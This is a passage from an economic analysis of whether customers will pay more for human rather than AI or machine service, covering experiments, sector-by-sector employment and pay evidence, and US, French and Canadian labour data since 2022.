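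Obligation appears to influence what people pay when they talk to someone, but not when that person is a distant stranger. Buyers in the games market didn't offer more when a stranger would get the money, though nearly two-thirds of the readers who said they would pay more for human writing cited writers' livelihoods. Borrowers did pay more after speaking to a person. Obligation may also help personal trainers and tutors, since it is easier to skip a session with an app than to leave somebody waiting. In that case the human would make the service work better, and a company could justify the cost without relying on customers' preference for people.

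The large penalties for AI come mostly from studies that asked people for their opinions without requiring them to spend money. When people had to pay, the difference was small or absent for games and for the story. The main exception is Imas and Mandel's experiment with prints, which varied scarcity as well as the maker. Forecasts based on surveys of people's preference for human work will therefore probably overstate what they will spend on it.

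### What nobody has tested

Almost all of these experiments vary who wrote, drew or designed something. The interviewers and debt collectors talked to people live, but only by voice. No buyer in these experiments pays to have a person in the same room, which is what most of the jobs on Imas's list consist of.

Such a test is difficult to build because a patient can see whether a nurse or a machine has come through the door, whereas a researcher can put a different label on a game. No robot yet moves like a nurse, so any in-person comparison today would mix the value of human company with the effect of the robot's clumsiness. A video call would get closer, since patients could all see the same face and hear the same words, with some told it was a live nurse and others told it was an AI. That would measure the value of a person's attention, but not of physical touch.

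The experiments also use sessions that last under an hour, so they can't show how buyers' preferences will change over time. A customer who chooses a person today, while AI service is still new, might stop caring after five years of good service from machines, or might come to miss people.

These experiments also provide little evidence on how the premium changes with income. Imas's forecast requires the premium to grow faster than people's budgets as they get richer. To test it, researchers would have to offer the same service with and without a person to households with very different incomes, at prices high enough to matter. A preference worth a few cents on a 37-cent game can't show whether a family would pay $18 extra for a barber, or several thousand dollars a year for a human tutor.

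## Where the premium holds, sector by sector

Businesses have sold human and machine versions of the same service side by side for more than a century. This record is messier than an experiment because the two versions are never quite equal, but it covers customers spending their own money.

The sectors can be compared on four questions: whether a machine alternative is on sale, whether buyers who can choose pick the person, whether jobs have held up, and whether the worker's pay reflects the preference. Only a sector where all four answers are yes offers good evidence that a human premium keeps people in decent work.

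### Live music, sport and chess

Musicians have long competed with machines. After sound films began to replace cinema orchestras, TIME's *Musicians' Plight* (1929) reported that Joseph Weber, president of the musicians' union, was trying to work out whether machines would replace American musicians as they had replaced horses.

In an optimistic essay for EIG, Ozimek notes that more than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since at least 1850. A reader commented that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person.

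Old census counts support the reader. The 1900 figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Report on Occupations* and the later ones from the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*:

| Year | Musicians and music teachers | Per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 92,000 | 3.2 |
| 1910 | 139,000 | 3.7 |
| 1920 | 130,000 | 3.1 |
| 1930 | 165,000 | 3.4 |
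| 1940 | 167,000 | 3.2 |
| 1950 | 166,000 | 2.8 |
| Now (musicians and composers only) | over 200,000 | about 1.2 |

The modern count leaves out music teachers, which exaggerates the fall. But the United States would need about 540,000 musicians and music teachers to match the 1900 share, so the omission would explain the whole fall only if there were about 340,000 uncounted teachers.

Recorded music was slow to reduce musicians' share of the workforce, which was the same in 1940 as in 1900, decades after the phonograph and the player piano went on sale. After 1940, the number of musicians stayed flat while the workforce grew. Musicians didn't disappear from the workforce as horses did, but as Americans got richer, they spent most of the extra money on other things, much as Trammell's story of the Mongolian singers would suggest.

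Religious, civic and similar organisations provide 35% of jobs for musicians and singers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers*, while performing arts companies and related businesses provide 14%. A congregation that wants an organist probably prefers a person to a recording, but the organist still loses the job if the congregation closes. The Bureau expects falling church participation to slow the occupation's growth.

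Musicians' pay looks high by the hour but low by the year. Their median pay was $42.45 an hour in 2024, compared with $23.80 for all jobs. The musicians' figure excludes the self-employed, who hold 47% of the jobs, and many musicians find only occasional work. Data USA's *Musicians and singers* gives their average annual pay as $39,480, compared with $69,878 for all workers.

An earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* listed median hourly pay of $28.15 and 187,600 jobs in 2018. By 2024, pay had risen by half and the number of jobs had fallen 9%, to 169,800. Data USA, however, counts almost exactly as many musicians in 2024 as in 2018, so it isn't clear that the occupation has shrunk.

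Chess is a clearer test, because a free phone app can now play better than the world champion. Spectators still prefer to watch people, as Trammell concedes. Most other sports have no machine competitors, and few fans seem to want them. The preference for humans is about as strong in sport as anywhere, but it supports few workers, because millions of people can watch the same match. Most of the money goes to the best players, and even the strongest club player in town earns nothing from it.

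### Restaurants, cafés and hotels

Waiting tables has grown much faster than the workforce. The 1900 census counted 107,430 waiters, or 3.7 in every 1,000 workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waiters and Waitresses* gives 2.28 million jobs in 2025, or about 13 in every 1,000. (Ozimek's figure of 1.9 million is lower because it counts people, and some waiters have two jobs.)

Some of these waiters do work that servants once did in private homes. In 1900 about 1.5 million American women worked in private households, or 29% of all working women, according to the Census Bureau. The number reached 2.3 million in 1940 and fell to about 1.1 million by 1970, less than 4% of working women.

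That decline complicates Imas's argument, because Americans bought less of a very personal service even as they became much richer. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over part of the work, and better-paid jobs drew women away from it. Most families apparently wanted clean clothes and a cooked dinner more than a maid. Restaurants gained from the same change, since someone still had to cook and serve the meals that families stopped making at home.

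The survival of waiters is weaker evidence of diners' preferences than Ozimek suggests, because tablets can't bring food to the table. The Bureau expects self-service technology and takeaway meals to reduce the need for waiters, but it still projects 2% more waiter jobs by 2035, compared with 3% more jobs across all occupations. When Ozimek wrote, it forecast a 1% decline for waiters.

Waiters earn a median of $16.94 an hour including tips, about 31% less than the $24.51 for all jobs. Hotels sell service more explicitly than most restaurants do, but they pay waiters only 16 cents an hour more. Diners may well enjoy being looked after by a person, but so many people can do the work that restaurants don't have to pay much for it.

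The premium on human service may hold better in luxury settings. *Human or Robot?* (2025), a study of parcel delivery by Li, Ma and colleagues, cites research showing that luxury customers are less keen on service robots than customers in ordinary settings. The suggested explanation is that luxury customers like to feel superior to whoever is serving them, and a robot doesn't give them that feeling. This is an unflattering version of Imas's argument about status, and it applies only to the luxury part of the trade.

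Wine waiters are a fairer test, since a free app now provides much of the knowledge restaurants used to hire them for. Vivino identifies a bottle from a photograph of its label and gives its price and rating, and people have downloaded it more than 70 million times. In *The $2 hot dog strategy* (2026), the business professor Howard Yu argues that sommeliers have nonetheless become more celebrated since the app appeared in 2010. He cites a popular documentary and a record number of people passing an advanced exam in 2025. This evidence shows that many people want to be sommeliers, but not how many restaurants employ one or whether their pay has risen.

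In April 2025, Niccol told investors that Starbucks, the chain in Imas's opening example, had changed its mind after cutting staff hours in its cafés in the hope that equipment would make up for them. The company later announced more than $500 million of extra staff hours in its American cafés.

Starbucks changed more than the seats and cups at about the same time. It set out to cut its menu by about 30%, stopped charging extra for non-dairy milk, and introduced software that decides the order in which baristas make drinks. It also wanted the extra staff to serve drinks within four minutes. The case is better evidence that the company had overestimated its machines than that customers value the barista.

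### Care, teaching and therapy

Care is the largest and fastest-growing group on Imas's list. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects health care and social assistance to provide about 37% of new American jobs up to 2035. Presence is also most obviously essential in this sector, because tasks such as bathing a frail person can't be done remotely.

As with home aides, the growth reflects need and provides almost no evidence of a human premium, because no company sells a machine that can dress a patient or mind a baby at a price a family would consider. Hospitals weren't choosing nurses over machines during the sector's earlier growth either, when the number of trained nurses rose from about 12,000 in the 1900 census to 491,000, including students, by 1950.

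Presence doesn't bring childcare workers good pay either. Like home aides, they earn far less than most workers. Their median pay was $34,980 in 2025, compared with $50,980 for all jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

Care work pays little partly because a carer can look after only a few people at a time. If a childcare worker minds four toddlers, each family has to pay $8,745 a year towards the worker's wages, before rent, food and insurance. Raising the worker's pay to the national median would cost each family another $4,000. Many parents who highly value a kind, attentive carer don't have the money, and some will cut their own hours or ask a grandmother instead. The Bureau projects that the number of childcare jobs will fall by 2% by 2035.

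Training and licensing also affect pay, as they do for aides and nurses. Elementary school teachers, who also spend the day with children, earned a median of $62,310 in 2024, about 78% more than childcare workers earned in 2025. Teachers need a degree and usually a licence, and taxes fund most of their salaries. Parents probably care just as much about a three-year-old as about an eight-year-old.

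Low pay may also erode whatever premium exists by driving aides to leave. Wagedex's *Career Outlook & Job Growth*, which republishes government figures, lists about 766,000 openings a year for home aides, far more than the occupation's growth can account for, so most must come from people leaving. A client who gets a new aide every few months can't become attached to any of them. If clients value a particular aide more than human presence in general, high turnover destroys much of the value that might have justified better pay.

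Machines can already supply the talking part of care, so the premium may be at risk in therapy and tutoring. In the experiments on sympathy, a modest majority chose a person when price was not a factor. No comparable figures exist for what clients do when a human therapist costs $150 an hour and a chatbot costs almost nothing. Many people who use a chatbot would never have paid for a therapist, so even a very popular chatbot might take few clients from therapists.

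AI could also give care workers more time with people. Yu reports that the Permanente Medical Group, a large American medical practice, used software that listens to visits and writes the notes in more than 2.5 million patient visits in a little over a year. Yu urges companies to spend the time saved on the customer. Whether they do will depend on who is paying, because an insurer that pays per visit gives the practice a reason to add visits, even if patients would prefer otherwise.

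### Shops and call centres

Shops have offered machines as an alternative to cashiers for years, and Ozimek cites the 3.2 million Americans still working as cashiers as evidence that the human touch still matters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts the number at 3.1 million and expects it to fall by 200,600 by 2035, the largest loss of any occupation. Cashiers earn a median of $32,880 a year.

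Self-checkout is also a poor substitute, since it makes the customer do the cashier's work. Someone with a full trolley may queue for a cashier to avoid that work, without particularly wanting to chat. A shop that let customers walk out with their goods and charged them automatically would better test whether they miss the cashier.

Shop assistants, who advise as well as take payment, are holding up better. The Bureau expects their number to fall by only 0.3%, staying at about four million. It blames online shopping for the weakness in retail jobs. Ozimek is surely right that few people would buy an expensive watch or a suit from a kiosk, but shop assistants' median pay of $35,410 suggests that most of them sell cheaper things.

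A job's survival so far doesn't guarantee its future, as bank tellers show. Yu repeats the economist David Autor's point that the number of tellers kept growing for 30 years after cash machines arrived, as their work shifted from counting money to helping customers. An optimist writing midway through those years could have cited tellers as Ozimek cites waiters. The growth in teller jobs has since ended. The Bureau counts 339,200 tellers and expects 13.2% fewer by 2035.

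In call centres the company usually decides whether a customer talks to a person, so the customer's preference counts only if it affects sales. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

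The Philippines, one of the world's main call-centre locations, seems to contradict this. Its industry association says that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). Both figures could be right. The association includes firms that do bookkeeping, claims processing and other office work for foreign clients, and it has an interest in sounding confident. Companies in rich countries may also still be moving some calls to the Philippines while automating others. Filipino workers would then be gaining jobs because they cost less than American ones, which would not show that callers want a human.

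Demand for human service looks much stronger in surveys. CX Dive, a trade publication, reports one by the software company Medallia in which more than two-thirds of consumers thought machines would handle basic service while people became a feature of premium service. In another, for the insurer Zurich, consumers said they would pay more for human support. In a third, for the technology firm Ricoh, more than four in five said they would be more loyal to companies that put human service first.

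These surveys are weak evidence because companies that sell customer service technology or insurance commissioned them, and respondents didn't have to spend any money to back up their answers. Abel and Johnson found that readers who said they would pay more for human writing had offered no more for it a few minutes earlier. If customers acted as they say they would, companies that cut their call centres would be losing a lot of business and would have noticed.

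### Rides and delivery

Some customers pay more to avoid a person. In San Francisco, many people have chosen Waymo's driverless cars over Uber and Lyft, which have drivers and cost less. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found in spring 2025 that the average Waymo ride cost about $20, compared with about $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft.

The price gap is smaller than it looks, because passengers usually tip a driver. Waymo's cars are also newer than many drivers' own and all drive in the same cautious way, and some passengers were probably trying one out of curiosity. But a passenger who likes the quiet, or who feels safer alone at night, is paying for the absence of a driver, so the human premium for that passenger is negative.

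The record for parcel delivery is larger and more detailed. Li and colleagues analysed real paid orders from 32 pick-up stations that Alibaba's logistics company runs on Chinese university campuses. Between January and November 2024, customers could collect a parcel themselves, pay for a courier to bring it, or pay for a small delivery robot. Of 241,517 delivered parcels, robots carried 57% and couriers 43%. Customers fetched about 97% of all parcels on foot, so the robot and courier shares describe only the small minority who thought delivery was worth paying for.

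The 57% isn't a measure of how much customers like robots, because fees and waiting times differed. More useful are four stations that changed a fee during the year:

| Change in fee (yuan) | Change in the share choosing the robot |
|---|---|
| Courier cut from 2 to 1 | down 27 percentage points |
| Courier cut from 1 to free | down 20 points |
| Robot raised from 1.5 to 2.5 | down 15 points |
| Robot raised from 2.2 to 2.8 | down 1 point |

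One yuan is worth about 14 US cents. If that is enough to make a quarter of customers switch options, most of them can't care much who brings the parcel.

Customers were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the delivery robot when the parcel contained something embarrassing (condoms, sex toys or lingerie). The job applicants in the Philippines, most of whom chose to speak to an AI interviewer, may have had a similar reason. People sometimes prefer a machine because it isn't a person, and doctors and pharmacists also deal with a good deal of embarrassment.

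Customers were 1.6 points more likely to choose a courier in bad weather, but that difference disappeared when Li and colleagues compared each customer only with themselves. A customer's previous choice predicted the next one much better than the weather did. Compared with new customers, people who had used a robot last time were about 25 points more likely to choose one, and people who had used a courier were about 50 points less likely. Some of this reflects lasting differences between customers. If part of it is habit, a robot that is cheap in its first year may keep customers after its price goes up.

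The customers were students who were used to new technology and were ordering small items to a campus address. Someone whose only visitor that day is the delivery driver might choose differently. Still, delivery drivers meet customers face to face, and on this evidence very few customers would pay for that.

### Paid advice and creative desk work

Travel agents have survived a machine alternative for about three decades, and Ozimek counts 67,500 of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* puts the number at 61,500 in 2025 and projects that it will stay there until 2035, because people still want advice on unusual destinations and help when a trip goes wrong. The median agent earns $50,160, almost exactly the median for all jobs.

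The official count of travel agents was 74,100 in 2012, according to *Government Numbers Miss Strong Growth In Agent Market* (Rosen, 2016), and has fallen 17% since then. That comparison misses any earlier decline, because by 2012 people had been booking flights online for years. But the industry told Rosen that the official count also missed about 40,000 independent contractors, and if their number has grown, the trade may have shrunk very little. It seems clear that the remaining agents sell something other than booking a flight, and only to a small number of travellers.

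Yu cites a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which almost 80% of affluent households said they would rather pay a premium of at least half a percentage point for human advice than use a cheaper automated service. On savings of $1 million, half a point is $5,000 a year. Like the customer service surveys, this one records what people say they would do. It also doesn't distinguish wanting a person from reasonably believing that a good adviser gives better advice. Data on investors moving money between human and automated advisers would be better evidence.

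Online freelancing shows how buyers behave when they only want the finished work. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follows 49,610 people on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short jobs such as translating a contract or designing a logo. The data cover 2.26 million contracts from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released, to March 2026.

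For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang built a statistical model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer wins. It uses the freelancer's hourly rate and three kinds of information about skill: how freelancers describe themselves, their education and experience, and their ratings and feedback from past clients. They measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, then compared categories with high AI exposure, such as translation, with categories where AI can do very little, such as audio production.

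After ChatGPT, freelancers in the most exposed categories lost ground on several measures relative to those in unexposed ones:

| | Whole period after ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Weight of skill information | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Weight of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Part of the fall in the weight of skill is arithmetic, because the four weights add up to predicted demand and at least one must fall when contracts do. The weight of price could have fallen instead, but price came to matter more. Clients in exposed categories also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage in winning work. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients now expect AI to even out the quality of the work, so they see less reason to pay more for a good translator than a mediocre one.

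Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, so their data exclude anyone who had closed an account by then. If the freelancers who did worst were the most likely to leave, the true losses are larger. The weight of price had also been moving a little before ChatGPT, by about a seventh as much as afterwards.

The study shows what happens to freelancers whose clients never meet them and are buying a result, though it doesn't compare a person with a machine, because everybody on the site is human. As AI gets better at their work, clients seem to treat these freelancers more and more like interchangeable suppliers, and nothing in the study suggests that clients are starting to value them for being human. This agrees with the experiments on games and short stories, where a human maker added little or nothing to what buyers offered.

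Ozimek has a stronger case with selling, which is also a kind of advice. More than half a million Americans sell insurance and 1.6 million are sales representatives for manufacturers and wholesalers, even though a website can list prices and take orders. A good representative persuades customers to buy things they wouldn't otherwise have bought, as the human debt collectors persuaded borrowers to pay. These jobs are safe only as long as people are more persuasive than machines.

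### Work that the law reserves to people

Some buyers can't choose a machine even if they want one. Patients in most places need a licensed prescriber to get a controlled drug, and defendants face a human judge. Employment in these jobs doesn't depend on whether buyers prefer a person, so a large number of workers isn't evidence of a premium. Licensing can raise pay by limiting how many people can do the work.

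Legal protection doesn't guarantee jobs. Many American states license insurance claims adjusters, who are well paid, with a median of $78,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects 5.5% fewer of them by 2035. Even if the law requires a licensed adjuster to sign off on each claim, one adjuster can sign off on many more when software prepares the files. The Montefiore nurses lost their desk jobs in a similar way, although nursing is also licensed.

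No state is about to replace its prison officers with machines, and the job requires physical presence and legal authority. But the Bureau projects that their number will fall by 7.4%, because it depends on how many people a state locks up and how much it will spend on them.

Even restaurant jobs have a little legal protection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that most states require anyone who serves alcohol to be at least 18, and that servers have to check customers' ages. Customers can order wine on a tablet, but a person still has to bring it. These rules might keep one waiter on duty in a restaurant that could otherwise manage with none, but they wouldn't preserve a large waitstaff.

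### The sectors compared

Few sectors answer yes to all four questions, and in most of the largest ones a fair machine alternative doesn't exist yet.

| Sector | Machine alternative on sale? | Do buyers who can choose pick the person? | Have jobs held up? | Does pay reflect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live music | Yes, for over a century | Often at live events, rarely in cinemas | More musicians, but a much smaller share of workers | Good by the hour, poor by the year |
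| Sport and chess | Chess yes, most sports no | Yes, strongly | Yes, but there are few jobs | For the best players |
| Restaurants, cafés and hotels | For ordering and paying only | More so in expensive places | Yes | No, waiters earn about 31% below the median |
| Care, teaching and therapy | For conversation only | Slightly, when the choice is free | Yes, though childcare may shrink | No for aides and childcare; teachers and nurses earn more, largely for their training |
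| Shops and call centres | Yes | Unclear, and the company often decides | Cashiers and call centres are slipping | No |
| Rides and delivery | In some cities and campuses | Often not | Too early to tell | No sign of it |
| Advice and creative desk work | Yes | Some travellers and wealthy clients do | Falling in exposed freelance work | Less and less for freelancers |
| Work reserved by law | Varies | They have no choice | Mixed | Often, because licences limit supply |

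## Jobs and pay in physical and desk work since 2022

The United States has fewer office jobs than in early 2023 and several million more jobs of other kinds. Imas would expect such a shift, as would Kording and Marinescu, whose bottleneck argument predicts that cheap desk work makes physical work more valuable. The timing also fits, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But rising interest rates in 2022, overhiring by many companies during the pandemic, or an ageing population could have moved jobs in the same direction without AI.

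### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path (reported in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

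The 1.5 million figure includes jobs that never existed, because it assumes office work would have kept growing at its old pace. The American workforce is growing more slowly than before, so some of the gap would probably have opened anyway. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on that assumption, and slower workforce growth can't explain why office jobs fell while others rose.

Companies mostly cut office jobs by hiring fewer people. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, that share hardly changed.

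Office companies are also producing more with fewer people. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, studied a core group of white-collar industries that account for a fifth of US jobs and more than 40% of GDP. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), their employment peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9% by early 2026, while their output kept growing. Employment at other private employers grew 4.1% over the same period. In the 2010s, the white-collar industries had added an average of 569,000 jobs a year.

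If AI were doing part of the work, one would expect fewer workers to produce more. But a company that hired too many people in 2021 could also let its staff shrink without producing less.

The 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere include work in hospitals and schools as well as in restaurants and on building sites, so it is hard to tell from the total which kind of work has gained. Workers without degrees seem to have done relatively well. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) discusses a Burning Glass analysis in which their unemployment rate moved closer to that of graduates. But that gap can also narrow because graduates do worse, as young graduates clearly have. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that they now get jobs at about the same rate as people with only a high school degree, according to ThePrint's *A college degree no longer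 helps you find a job faster*.

### Which jobs AI already does

To link job losses to AI, researchers first need to know how much of each job AI can do. They usually start with ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who scored each task in an occupation 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. By these ratings, AI could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% of those in office administration.

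Companies don't use AI for everything it could do, so Anthropic built a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if the task is rated as one a language model could speed up and people use Anthropic's model, Claude, for it at work often enough. Tasks Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks it helps a person with get half. The researchers then average the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

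Observed exposure gives full weight to work Claude automates and half weight to work done with its help. A bookkeeper who spends 50% of the week on invoice entry that Claude automates, 30% writing to suppliers with Claude's help, and 20% counting stock in a warehouse would score 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 65%. Computer programmers have the highest actual score, 75%, and data entry workers score 67%. Computing and mathematical occupations as a whole score 33%, far below the 94% that is possible in principle.

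About 30% of American workers have an observed exposure of zero because their tasks hardly appear in the data on Claude use. They include cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. The measure covers only software, so robots could still replace workers with zero exposure, such as dishwashers. It also can't distinguish between customers wanting a human bartender and nobody having built a good enough machine. It misses work that people do with other companies' models.

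Just before ChatGPT appeared, the quarter of workers most exposed to AI earned 47% more than the unexposed group and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Earlier automation often affected people in routine, lower-paid jobs. If AI reduces the demand for exposed work, many of the people affected will be those in well-paid jobs.

### Steady unemployment, weaker hiring

Anthropic then used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment in the group that scored zero. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and the slight rise for exposed workers can't be distinguished from zero. The method could detect a rise of about one percentage point, so a white-collar version of the Great Recession, with unemployment among exposed workers doubling from 3% to 6%,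 would have been easy to see.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated the analysis with newer data and again found that exposed workers were no worse off relative to others. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* that national unemployment was 4.2% in June and that McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. His forecast runs until 2030, so McCrory's figures make it look less likely but don't refute it.

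Unemployment is a poor measure of how people fare early in their careers. The survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation based on their last job, and a new graduate may never have had one. Some graduates return to university and stop counting as unemployed. Anthropic also tracked how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, their rate of entry into highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a barely statistically significant fall. Older workers show no such fall. McCrory's update notes that hiring of young people into exposed jobs has weakened over the past year.

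The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It includes only firms present in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that changes in ADP's customers aren't mistaken for changes in jobs. It divides occupations into five equal groups using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

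| Group of workers | Change in jobs, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | about +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

For every 100 young people who worked in each kind of occupation in November 2022, there are now 110 in the kind less exposed to AI and 89 in the more exposed kind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19% gap, because 89 is 19% below 110. About half the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in data up to July 2025.

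Several details suggest that AI is a cause of the decline. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people have Claude do tasks outright, while occupations where they use it as an aid have held steady or grown. A shortage of money in those industries would not easily explain why experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings, and worse at what people learn through practice. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for exposure to higher interest rates and for remote work.

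However, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education an occupation requires. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may affect graduates' jobs most, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, by the same team, reports that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers present their findings as descriptive facts, without claiming that AI caused them.

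ADP's data are also a weak guide to what has happened to in-person work. The sample has too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and it leaves out part-time staff, although many people in their early twenties wait tables or work in shops part-time. It includes only firms that lasted the whole period, which tend to have grown faster than others, so the 10% growth in young people's less exposed jobs may be too high for the country as a whole.

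### France and Canada

In France, young people have also had more trouble getting into office work. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), a French central bank study published in October 2026, finds that permanent hires of young people have fallen most since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The data cover more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

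The same study finds that fewer people are leaving these jobs, and that firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms. Part of the fall in hiring may therefore come from lower turnover. When employees stay, perhaps because they are nervous about finding another job, employers have fewer vacancies to fill. That still makes it harder for a 22-year-old to find a first job, but it is different from a company deciding that software can replace its junior staff.

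The effects of AI are also hard to separate from those of remote work, because the same jobs tend to suit both. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs to AI, on the grounds that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research with a different explanation, that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. New recruits learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, which they can't do if everyone is at home.

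French firms expected generative AI to reduce employment moderately over three years, according to a survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026 reported by Genre and Parpais. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees were using it, mainly in support functions. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, finds that redundancies blamed on AI are mostly in finance and IT, and warns that some companies cite AI to hide other reasons for cutting staff.

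Canada shows less sign of an AI effect. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was responsible for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). A decline in jobs such as cook and labourer suggests that AI was not the main cause.

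A general slowdown in the Canadian economy is a simpler explanation. Economists at the bank TD (TD Economics) note that unemployment rose by about 1.5 percentage points in two years, and that job growth and output growth slowed together both in industries exposed to AI and in those that were not. In American office industries, by contrast, output grew while jobs fell. Canadian unemployment has since fallen slightly, to 6.5% in June 2026, when young people gained 33,000 jobs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian youth found more work in June. Here's which sectors are hiring* (2026).

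The Bank of Canada sees no broad change in the labour market, but it finds that people may have a harder time than in 2019 getting jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. The United States may be ahead of Canada. The European Central Bank chose to study the country in *AI and the US Labour Market* because American firms were among the first to adopt AI and can change their staffing more easily.

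### Pay has moved less than jobs

Kording and Marinescu's argument implies that physical work is becoming scarce relative to desk work, so physical workers' pay should be rising faster. There is some sign of this in construction, which together with mining had the fastest wage growth of any industry in February 2026, at 5.7%, according to the staffing company 4 Corner Resources. Over the same year, the share of all workers who got no raise rose from 12.2% to 13.4%.

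Desk workers' pay hasn't dropped, although the bottleneck argument would predict that it would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted to AI by employing fewer young people, with little change to base pay. According to the summary in thenote.app's *AI and the US labour market*, the European Central Bank's study finds that the gap in job growth between occupations at high and low risk of replacement by AI widened from 2019 to 2025, but finds no matching gap in wages.

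Pay may only be slow to fall, since employers rarely cut salaries and find it easier to leave posts empty. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay at technology companies. If employers now hire only the strongest applicants, average starting pay can hold up even though a typical graduate's prospects have worsened.

Home aides remain the clearest case of jobs growing without good pay. Public programmes such as Medicaid pay for much of their work in the United States, so a shortage of aides doesn't raise their wages unless governments raise the rates they pay. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, proposes using the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Under a plan like that, care workers' pay would depend more on public budgets than on whether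 AI had made office work cheap.

### What the government expects by 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total US employment to grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. Its forecasts don't divide neatly into desk work and physical work:

| Occupational group | Projected change in jobs, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare support, including home aides | +13.3% |
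| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | +8.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% |
| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Production, such as factory work | −0.4% |
| Sales | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

The Bureau expects office support to lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any group, partly because of AI. But it expects computing, the group that AI can help with most, to grow at twice the average rate because companies will need people to build and run AI systems. It expects the number of data scientists to grow by 34.6%. Among physical jobs, it expects strong growth in health care, slightly below-average growth in transport and warehousing, and a small decline in factory work.

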